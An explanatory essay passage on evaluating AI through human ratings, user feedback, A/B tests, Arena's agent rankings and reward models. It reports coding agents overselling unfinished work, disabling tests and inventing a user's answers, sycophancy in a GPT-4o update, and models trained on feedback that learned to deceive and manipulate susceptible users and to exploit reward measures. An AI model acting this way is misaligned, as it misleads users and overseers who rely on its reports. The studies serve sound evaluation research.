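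A crowd might still have noticed it. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative, with complaints that it solves very hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression, not a survey, but it agrees with Epoch's grading better than the benchmarks do, and it suggests that ordinary users can notice serious weaknesses after working with a system for a while.

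### Expert panels

The obvious remedy for a lack of expertise is to ask experts. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote and vetted the tasks. Expert graders then compared the models' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. When the test that used freelance projects, including the one with the fake bathroom picture, began, a panel of 40 people decided whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work, according to Jones (2025) in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*.

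Such panels are slow and expensive. Suppose an expert takes two hours to check one piece of work, and so four hours to compare two. The 1,050 comparisons needed to detect a margin of 0.05 would take 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, for one pair of systems in one field.

On the other hand, good judges need fewer votes. The number of votes needed is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a rater is right, so experts who are right 90% of the time need a sixteenth as many as raters who are right 60% of the time. If the true margin is 0.05, that means about 1,600 expert votes instead of 26,000 from the public. Where the public is right less than half the time, no number of public votes can replace the experts' votes.

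An expert panel is a reasonable way to evaluate AI, but it is not evaluation by humanity at large. A few dozen people make the judgments, and everyone else has to trust them and whoever chose them. The public could have a say in choosing the experts or in what they look for, but that would be a different proposal from letting everyone rate the outputs.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Defenders of public ratings can reply that people constantly judge work they could not have done themselves, as diners do when they review meals they could not cook. The same question arose in a debate about whether people could hand AI safety research over to an AI system. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) doubted that people can reliably outsource thinking they could not do themselves. Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this argument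 would also rule out most office work, which consists of such outsourcing. Paulson argued that it succeeds because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

Wentworth replied that successful outsourcing usually has another explanation: the client could have done the job themselves, the product is standardised, or nobody really cares whether the work is good. One of Wentworth's examples is medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work. Another is an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to write an app to track customers and got a mess.

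A commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people can see that an app is slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, and said that the uncle had noticed. The uncle's difficulty was telling competent developers from incompetent ones beforehand. This concession is encouraging for the proposal, because raters judge results and do not have to predict them. But the uncle found the bugs by using the app, and someone who had only read the developer's description might have rated it highly.

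Another commenter listed achievements that were hard to produce and easy to verify, including the Moon landing and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. But no vaccinated person could tell from experience whether the vaccine had worked, so even a million ratings could not have distinguished it from salt water. Researchers had to run a trial, giving some people a placebo and counting infections in both groups, though this was still easier than inventing the vaccine.

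So the reply holds only for faults that people run into when they use the output, such as a program that crashes or a letter with the wrong tone. Other faults stay hidden or turn up long after the rating, as a bad clause in a contract might.

### Help for raters

A third possibility is to give ordinary people better tools for judging, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person decides between them. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about passages that the human judges could not read, taken from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. But each question had a known answer in the text, which makes it an easier case than judging a business plan.

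AI models could also check facts. Arena argues that they are increasingly better at this than people, and it has already used them to check 2 million claims. Its checks affect the ranking after people have voted. A platform could instead show voters, before they vote, which claims failed a check, and leave the decision to them.

AI critics have weaknesses too. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity for signs that its output is flawed. The detector had been almost perfect at catching flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did no better than chance on misleading programs that arose from ordinary training. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects but concluded that it still needed human judges.

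Assisted rating is still evaluation by humanity at large as long as people make the final judgment. A person who reads a debate or a list of failed fact-checks and then votes is still the rater, just as a juror is still a juror after hearing expert witnesses. Arena's combined ranking is a hybrid because AI agents decide the accuracy part.

Shared assistance also brings back the problem of shared errors. If a billion people always follow the same fact-checker, and it is wrong about 5% of claims, their majority verdict will be wrong about the same 5%. Several independently built checkers would help, as long as they did not all make the same mistakes.

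## Feedback from everyday internet use

People constantly react to AI systems without being asked. They press a thumbs-down, retype a question, paste an answer into an email or stop using the system. If companies can interpret these reactions as ratings, the shortage of ratings mostly disappears. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had received ten answers a week, and one answer in 1,000 had drawn a reaction, OpenAI would have gained 5 million ratings a week, more than Arena collected in its first 16 months.

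The reactions also come from people using the right inputs, at least for that product. With a medical chatbot, for example, the feedback is about questions that patients actually ask. Users often put the output to use, so they notice problems, such as a crash or the wrong tone, that a visitor to a voting site would miss.

Some of this feedback is explicit, meaning a deliberate rating such as a thumbs-up. Most of it is implicit, meaning a judgment inferred from behaviour such as a click, a correction, a download or a return visit. Implicit feedback takes no effort from users, but the inference can be wrong. Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did.

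### From a click to a preference

People click mostly on search results near the top of the list, so counting each click as a vote would mainly reward results for already being ranked high.

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) proposed treating clicks on search results as comparisons. Suppose someone clicks results 1, 3 and 7. They probably read result 2 and skipped it, so they seem to prefer 3 to 2. For the same reason, they seem to prefer 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 shows no preference, because there was nothing above it to skip.

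Joachims trained a ranking program on preferences of this kind, then tested it against Google by merging the two rankings into one list. At every depth, the list held nearly equal numbers of results from each, so neither ranking had an advantage in position. In 88 searches, users clicked more of the new program's results 29 times and more of Google's 13 times. The other searches were ties or drew no clicks. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance, but the users were a small group of researchers and students.

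In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues later tested the assumption about what people read by recording students' eye movements while they searched. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. When the researchers secretly swapped those two results, the students still favoured whichever was on top. Clicks also depended on the alternatives, since students given a worse list clicked worse results. Even so, when a student skipped one result and clicked another below it, human judges agreed that the clicked result was better about 80% of the time.

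A simple correction treats a click as two events, looking and liking:

P(click) = e_k · r,

where e_k is the probability that a user looks at position k, and r is the probability that they click a result they have looked at. Suppose 90% of users look at the first position and 20% at the fifth. If the first result gets 180 clicks per 1,000 searches and the fifth gets 80, their values of r are 0.2 and 0.4. The fifth result is twice as attractive despite having fewer than half the clicks. A search engine can estimate e_k by randomly swapping results in a small share of searches and seeing how many clicks each one gains or loses. The formula still ignores the trust people place in a top result after looking at it.

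A chatbot usually shows only one answer, so there is no skipped alternative to compare it with. A company can see that a user accepted the answer, but not whether the user would have liked another one better.

### Votes on public forums

Public forums show rival answers to the same question, scored by people who had their own reasons to read them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used these votes as early training data for a reward model. They paired higher-scored posts with lower-scored ones from Reddit and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also paired reverted Wikipedia edits with the text that editors restored, which was presumably better. After training on these pairs, a model needed fewer human comparisons made specifically for training.

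Forum votes have their own position bias. Early answers have more time to collect votes, and high scores attract readers who then vote too. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured the second effect in *Social Influence Bias*, using an experiment with about 101,000 comments on a news site. Giving randomly chosen comments a single upvote as soon as they appeared raised their final scores by 25% on average.

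Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) released 385,000 comparisons of Reddit comments alongside *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. To control for timing, they kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not the older one. A head start therefore can't explain the higher score, although a lucky first vote still can.

Forum questions also differ from what people ask a chatbot. For example, few people post their employment contract on Reddit. People write the forum answers, so a reward model trained on the votes has to generalize both to different questions and to answers written by machines.

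### Buttons, rephrasings and return visits

Chat products yield more kinds of feedback than forums do, and most are ambiguous. A user who copies an answer may want to use it or to show a colleague how bad it is. Someone who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. A return visit the next day could mean that the first answer worked or that it didn't.

Feedback is clearest when the product asks for a small decision that the user must make anyway. The code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company describes an example in which the model gains 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing for staying silent. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

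0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. A new version trained on live users' decisions made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This shows that the suggestions became more welcome, but a programmer can accept a line with a subtle security flaw, and the model would still receive the 0.75 reward.

In open conversation, users give much of their feedback in their next message. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) distinguished users who repeat or rephrase a request, point out an error, supply the correction, ask for clarification, or express thanks. They read a sample of chats by hand and found feedback in as many as 30% of them. They then used a language model to extract hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million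 conversations, and training on these examples improved a model.

So even on the best estimate, about 70% of conversations contain no such reaction. A rephrased question also doesn't always mean the answer was bad, because people rephrase when they realise their own question was unclear. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi studied two large collections of chats and found that training on the content of users' complaints improved answers to short questions written for a test, but not to longer, more realistic ones.

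More data can make up for random errors in interpreting people's reactions. By the same formula as for unreliable raters, a method that identifies the user's preference correctly 75% of the time halves the measured margin between two systems, so it needs four times as many reactions. A product with millions of users can collect that many. But more reactions won't correct a systematic error, such as the one that arises if polite users thank a chatbot for wrong answers as warmly as for right ones.

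### Comparing two versions on live users

To test two versions of a system, a company gives each user one of them at random and compares the results, a method known as an A/B test. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. Companies rarely compare systems whose users chose them, because people who pay for an expensive model may have harder tasks, which would make it look worse.

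If a share s of users succeed with the old version, the number needed for each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of δ is about

n ≈ 21 · s(1 − s) / δ².

With s = 60% and a difference of one percentage point, that comes to about 50,000 users per version. A large product could get that many users in minutes.

An A/B test shows how a change affects whatever the company measures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) reports tests of entertainment chatbots on groups of 10,000 new daily users. When the chatbots gave answers that a model predicted would keep people talking, conversations were up to 70% longer and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. This is strong evidence that the method held people's attention, but it doesn't show whether they were better off.

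Sometimes a measure improves because the product has become worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Microsoft's Bing search engine return very poor results to some users. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements had become more useful than the results. A chatbot company that counted messages could likewise mistake a worse product for a better one.

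Randomisation also doesn't control who presses a feedback button. If one of two equally good versions asks for feedback after it succeeds, more of its satisfied users will respond and its approval rate will rise. A company can avoid this by looking at outcomes for everyone it assigned to a version, such as whether they came back, but those outcomes are more ambiguous.

### Agent Arena

In June 2026 Arena applied random assignment to AI agents. Its earlier rankings relied on people comparing two answers, which is impractical when an agent spends an hour building a website. In Agent Arena, a user gives a single agent a real task, and the platform chooses at random which model directs the work. It then scores the session on five signals:

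- **Confirmed success.** The user can press approve or disapprove after every turn, and the last press for a task counts.
- **Praise versus complaint.** The task succeeds if messages such as "looks great" outnumber messages such as "this is broken".
- **Steerability.** When the user corrects the agent, the correction succeeds if the user accepts the fix, and fails if the user rejects it or gives up.
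- **Bash recovery.** Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer. After a command fails through the model's fault, Arena counts the attempts until one works, with an extra penalty for giving up.
- **Tool hallucination.** The task fails if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much choosing a particular model changes the result, compared with drawing a model at random. If Y is the result of a session and all M models have an equal chance in the comparison, the effect of model m is

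effect(m) = E[Y | m] − (1/M) · Σ E[Y | j],

where E[Y | m] is the average result with model m and the sum runs over all the models. A model whose users confirm success 70% of the time, when the average across models is 60%, has an effect of +10 points. Arena calculates this separately for each signal, averages the five effects, and gives recent sessions more weight.

Scores on this scale depend on which other models are included, because a strong new model raises the average and lowers every other model's effect. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed 49 models and 1.79 million sessions, with Claude Opus 5 first at +12.19% and Claude Fable 5 second at +12.01%, both on their "High" setting. That is about 37,000 sessions per model, and even if every session yielded a result on every signal, chance could easily produce the 0.18-point gap between the top two.

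The tasks are far more varied than a test designer could plan. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Of these, 17.5% involved writing code, 10.8% research, and 10.6% planning and brainstorming. About 8% of recent sessions ended with an input of at least a million tokens.

Users' judgments of the results are less dependable than the tasks they supply. Coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each, and few users will have read that much before approving it. Arena also describes agents that present partly finished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believes such an agent may well praise it.

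Only three of the five signals depend on users' reactions, and two of those require interpreting what users wrote. The other two signals, bash recovery and tool hallucination, come from the computer's records. An agent can't easily improve them by flattering users, but it can run every command correctly and still build the wrong thing.

Arena revised the method on 18 November 2026 and now reports scores on an index instead of percentages. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, based on 1.06 million sessions and 69 models, lists four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly ahead of both, with 1,346 points to Fable's 1,338, so Fable's overall lead came from the other signals. A buyer who cares only about task completion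 might reasonably choose Sonnet, whose median task cost $8.38, compared with $33.11 for Fable.

### Failures found by reading the logs

A user who doesn't know that an agent deleted a file can't complain about it. The session record may still show the deletion, so researchers have begun to look for failures there instead of in users' reactions.

In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the top scorers, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely reported that they had run checks. Finding a false report requires comparing it with what the agent did. At ten minutes a session, reading them all would take 15,000 hours, so AI judges presumably did most of the reading.

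*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work, 4,990 of them from a public collection called SWE-chat. Claude Opus 5 read each session, following written rules for two kinds of misbehaviour: overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and evading oversight, for instance by switching off a test without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every verdict that Opus 5 had marked as severe, and could overturn it.

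Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions (about 90) and severe evasion of oversight in 1.9%. In one session, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user 16 questions but returned nothing. The agent invented all 16 answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user found out only when they saw the summary, and asked where the answers had come from.

These rates are rough. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose sessions had unusually explicit rules about code review. The judge also detected omissions less reliably than false statements, which suggests that the true rate of misleading reports is higher. Because people chose their own models, often for different kinds of work, the study can't show which model behaves best. Arena avoids this problem by assigning models at random.

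Everyday use can also supply the inputs for a separate test. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an agent safety ranking that Arena published in December 2026. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, such as help with fraud or hacking, from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models in a sealed environment, and other AI models scored the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% to 44.2%.

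The model with the highest rate, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If every request had been equally likely to succeed on each try, that figure would have been about 95%, so some requests must be much more likely to succeed than others.

In all of this work, users supplied the inputs and AI models did much or all of the judging, so it is a hybrid of crowdsourced and automated evaluation. AI judges have their own biases, and Arena found that they preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. The coding study sensibly had a rival company's model check the severe cases, although two models can miss the same problems.

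### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the best-known failure of user feedback. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

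Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI later judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes made the effect worse.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the other results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

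Within days, users were posting conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans and supported someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

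A bigger A/B test would not have prevented this. The test measured whether people liked the new model, and its result was probably correct. But people disliked what they learned about the model when they saw how it talked to everyone else. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may believe it, but a reader who sees the same praise for a dozen terrible plans can tell that it is worthless. Ordinary users therefore quickly caught the problem through public discussion, whereas separate ratings of individual answers had favored the new model.

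OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and add tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

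When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many users asked for the older model's warmth that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Some may have wanted flattery, while others may have valued a friendly manner that did them no harm, and a count of thumbs-up ratings can't distinguish between the two.

### Models that learn whom to please

Sycophancy is easy to notice when a model shows it to everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues asked whether training on feedback could teach a model to behave badly only with the people who reward it for doing so. They trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by another AI model, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking.

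The models reliably learned to win approval in harmful ways. A booking assistant told users that a failed reservation had gone through, and a therapy chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, but behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

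This would look like an improvement in an A/B test. Suppose 70% of users approve of the original model, and the manipulative version raises approval among the susceptible 2% to 100%. Overall approval would rise by 0.6 points, which a test with about 120,000 users per version would probably detect. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would expect to see one with a susceptible user.

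Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety training and by having an AI judge remove bad examples. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The study's main limit is that its users were simulated and designed to approve of manipulation. It shows that models trained this way can learn to find and exploit susceptible people who reward manipulation, but not how many real users would reward it.

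Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

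*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An AI system classified the conversations by their potential to distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Because the classification came from AI and the approval from users, the study allows a rare comparison between the two kinds of evidence. The users who gave ratings may differ from those who did not, and some may have been right that the advice helped them.

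User feedback is still useful to developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta partly to earn "love" reactions from users, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in live A/B tests. They report that optimizing harder for reactions led the model to exploit the measure, so they had to balance it against the other rewards. Those have to come from some judgment besides the user's immediate reaction.

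### Consent, privacy and silent users

Unlike people who vote on Arena, people who ask a chatbot about a rash mostly don't think of themselves as raters. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied the privacy policies of six large American AI developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Users can often opt out, but only if they know the setting exists. Even a thumbs-down can reveal more than people expect, because a company may keep the whole conversation along with the rating.

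Removing names doesn't fully protect people's privacy, since the details of a conversation can identify them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found personal information in unexpected parts of public chat logs, including 48% of translation requests. Someone who has a letter translated also discloses what its sender wrote, without the sender's consent.

Stronger privacy protection can make feedback less representative of actual use, and representativeness is one of the main reasons to collect feedback this way. AI companies commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, so feedback from hospitals and law firms is likely to be scarce while feedback from hobbyists is plentiful. A company could partly correct this imbalance by measuring results on a customer's own computers and sending back only totals.

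Satisfied users also produce more data than disappointed ones. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who like 90% of its answers and hold 100 conversations each, and another 1,000 who like 30% and leave after two. Even if every conversation ended with an honest rating, 89% of all ratings would be positive, while the average user's approval rate would be 60%. Giving each user equal weight corrects the figure, if the company still has the records of those who left.

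Feedback from everyday use doesn't show what people think if they have never tried the product, or if they are affected by AI systems that others use, such as a job applicant whose letter a chatbot summarises for an employer. To learn their views, someone has to choose them at random and ask.

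## Predicting ratings for inputs nobody has rated

Premise 2 of the objection is that ratings on some inputs do not show how a system behaves on others. Reward models provide a test of this premise. Developers train a reward model on answers that people have rated, and it then predicts how people would rate any answer to any other input. If its predictions are accurate enough, people don't have to rate answers to every input.

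### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train simulated robots on tasks such as a backflip, where success is hard to define with a formula. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, while the robot's controller learned by trial and error to earn high scores from that network. The backflip took about an hour of human feedback. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did.

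A reward model for a chatbot takes in an input and an answer and returns a single score, r. It converts two scores into a prediction with the Bradley-Terry formula that leaderboards use, here without the chess scaling:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

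loss = −ln P(the answer the person chose).

Suppose a simple reward model has one adjustable number, w, and scores an answer as w times the number of the user's questions it deals with. People have compared ten pairs in which one answer dealt with one more question than the other, and they preferred the fuller answer eight times. With w = 0, the model predicts an even chance for every pair, and the total loss is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93. The loss is smallest, at 5.00, when w = ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives the fuller answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The loss can't reach zero, because no value of w fits all ten choices.

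The trained model also predicts preferences for pairs unlike any that people compared. If one answer to a new prompt deals with two more questions than its rival, the predicted odds that people will prefer it are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. That figure depends on the model's built-in assumption that each extra question counts as much as the last.

Real reward models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers usually build them from language models, which have already learned much about which texts are similar. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless raters by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either choice never goes above 95%.

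### Arena's AutoEval

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks a new model before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes, and uses it in four steps:

1. Take real prompts from contests on the site, along with an answer that another model gave.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both answers with the reward model, and convert the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer.
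4. Put these probabilities into the usual ranking calculation, together with people's votes on the other models.

This takes less than an hour, whereas collecting enough votes takes days. Arena labels the score as AutoEval and updates it once people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to every model released after that. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from people's votes at more than 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. A model with a 15-point lead wins only 52.2% of votes, and detecting that lead directly would take about 5,700 votes.

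This is strong evidence against premise 2 as a general claim, because votes on old models' answers were enough to predict quite precisely how people would rank models that did not yet exist. Arena was testing its own product, but it publishes the human rankings, so a badly wrong AutoEval score would embarrass it within days.

The test used prompts from Arena's own visitors, so it does not show that the reward model could rank systems for a hospital. The reward model also reproduces voters' mistakes, so if voters prefer a confident false answer, a model that predicts their votes well will score that answer higher too. Arena acknowledges that preferences keep changing, so the reward model needs continual training on new votes.

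### Why a ranking is easier to predict than an answer's quality

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and AI judges on 16,038 Arena votes comparing 20 models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that Christiano and colleagues used.) One of the best reward models, Athene-RM-70B, matched only 66.6% of individual votes, excluding ties, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking.

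Part of the explanation is that individual votes are partly unpredictable. If 70 people in 100 would prefer answer A, even a perfect predictor matches only 70% of their votes. Averaging over many predicted votes explains the rest. Suppose a predictor matches 66% of the votes for each system. It then shrinks every preference margin to 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32 of its true size, so a margin of 0.05 becomes 0.016. Detecting a margin that small takes about 10,000 machine votes, which cost very little.

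Averaging works only if the errors don't favour particular systems. Frick and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with two different sets of instructions. It matched 67.3% of votes with the first set and 65.3% with the second, but the correlation with the voters' ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.85. Presumably the second set of instructions caused more errors that consistently helped some models and hurt others.

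Averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular answer is right. The researchers also gave the predictors pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer, where guessing would be right half the time. The best predictor chose correctly 69% of the time on average across five subjects, and none did better than 63% on a set of difficult science questions. These are 2024 models, and newer ones are probably better, but a predictor can rank systems very well and still be nearly useless to a patient who wants to check one dose.

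A reward model's accuracy at ranking systems was also a poor guide to how useful it was in training. Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of a small language model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Reward models that matched more individual votes tended to produce better chatbots, but how accurately they ranked systems had almost no relation to chatbot quality. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model.

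### AI judges and their own answers

An AI judge is a general language model asked to compare two answers, so it needs no votes for training. Arena reports that its reward model predicts people's preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also found that these judges struggle to choose between two strong answers.

Self-preference is a more serious problem for rankings. Arena found in September 2026 that model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people do. At that rate, a model whose answers people preferred in 40% of contests would choose them in 68% when acting as the judge. Having the judge compare more answers would not help, because the bias always favours the same system.

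The reason models favour their own writing may be that they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from other authors' with some accuracy. When the researchers used further training to change how well models could do this, the bias rose and fell with that ability.

Two later papers question how much of the measured preference is bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that stronger models may prefer their own answers because those answers are better, which is hard to check on subjective tasks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in the usual experimental method and estimates that addressing it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

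Arena's figure partly avoids the first objection because it compares judges with people. A judge's preference for its own answer might still be correct where voters missed an error in the other answer. Until this is settled, it is sensible not to let a model judge contests it takes part in.

### Many rules fit the same ratings

More than one rule will fit any set of human ratings, however large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, illustrates this with a program that learns to sort pictures into two groups. The program is trained on pictures of two smiling people, a frowning person, a cat and a mountain, and learns to group the two smiling people together. Even a million pictures like these may not determine whether a tiny smiley face made of molecules belongs in that group, though the programmers may think they have taught the program the concept of happiness. A powerful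 AI whose goal was to produce whatever the program puts in that group might fill the world with such faces.

The simple reward model above has the same problem. Suppose that in all ten pairs, the answer that dealt with more questions was also 100 words longer. A model that scored answers by length, at 1.39 points per 100 words, would have the same loss of 5.00. But it would give a high score to a long answer that deals with none of the questions, while the original model would give that answer a low score. A few comparisons of short, complete answers with long answers that deal with none of the questions would distinguish between the two models, but another million ratings of the original kind would not.

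To find comparisons that a predictor might get wrong, Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors on different samples of the ratings and asked people to compare the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This crude method made results worse on some tasks, and it can't find cases that all the predictors get wrong in the same way.

The argument shows that ratings alone can't determine what a model will do on every unrated input, but not that models usually learn a bizarre rule. A reward model built from a language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people distinguish happiness from drawings of smiles, and AutoEval's accuracy would be very surprising if reward models generalised arbitrarily. Anyone can also measure how often a predictor is wrong on ordinary inputs by checking its predictions against human votes held back from training. Molecular smiley faces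 would not appear in that check, but they become a problem if something searches for them.

### Optimising against the predictor

Training a system to earn high scores from a reward model is a search of this kind. It finds both answers that people would like and answers that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ratings. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised a language model against each small one. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest.

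As the optimisation became stronger, the true score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's own score kept going up. For best-of-n, the true score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. (It is the square root of a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors undo them. The score peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. If a better reward model halved β, developers could optimise twice as far and gain twice as much.

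More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. In their theory, the qualities of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the others. The best anyone can do is therefore to pick the best of those 2M, which gives a limit on the improvement over an average answer:

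gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the permitted divergence, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of a large group is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one, just as the tallest person in a city of a million is not much taller than the tallest in a town of a thousand. The formula also suggests setting K to roughly ln(pM), since a smaller value wastes information and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

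In this theory, with p = 1 and no limit on K, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 5.2 standard deviations. The 2.5 × 10^19 ratings that all of humanity could produce in a century would raise that limit to about 9.5, less than double, so the shortage of ratings reduces the possible gain surprisingly little.

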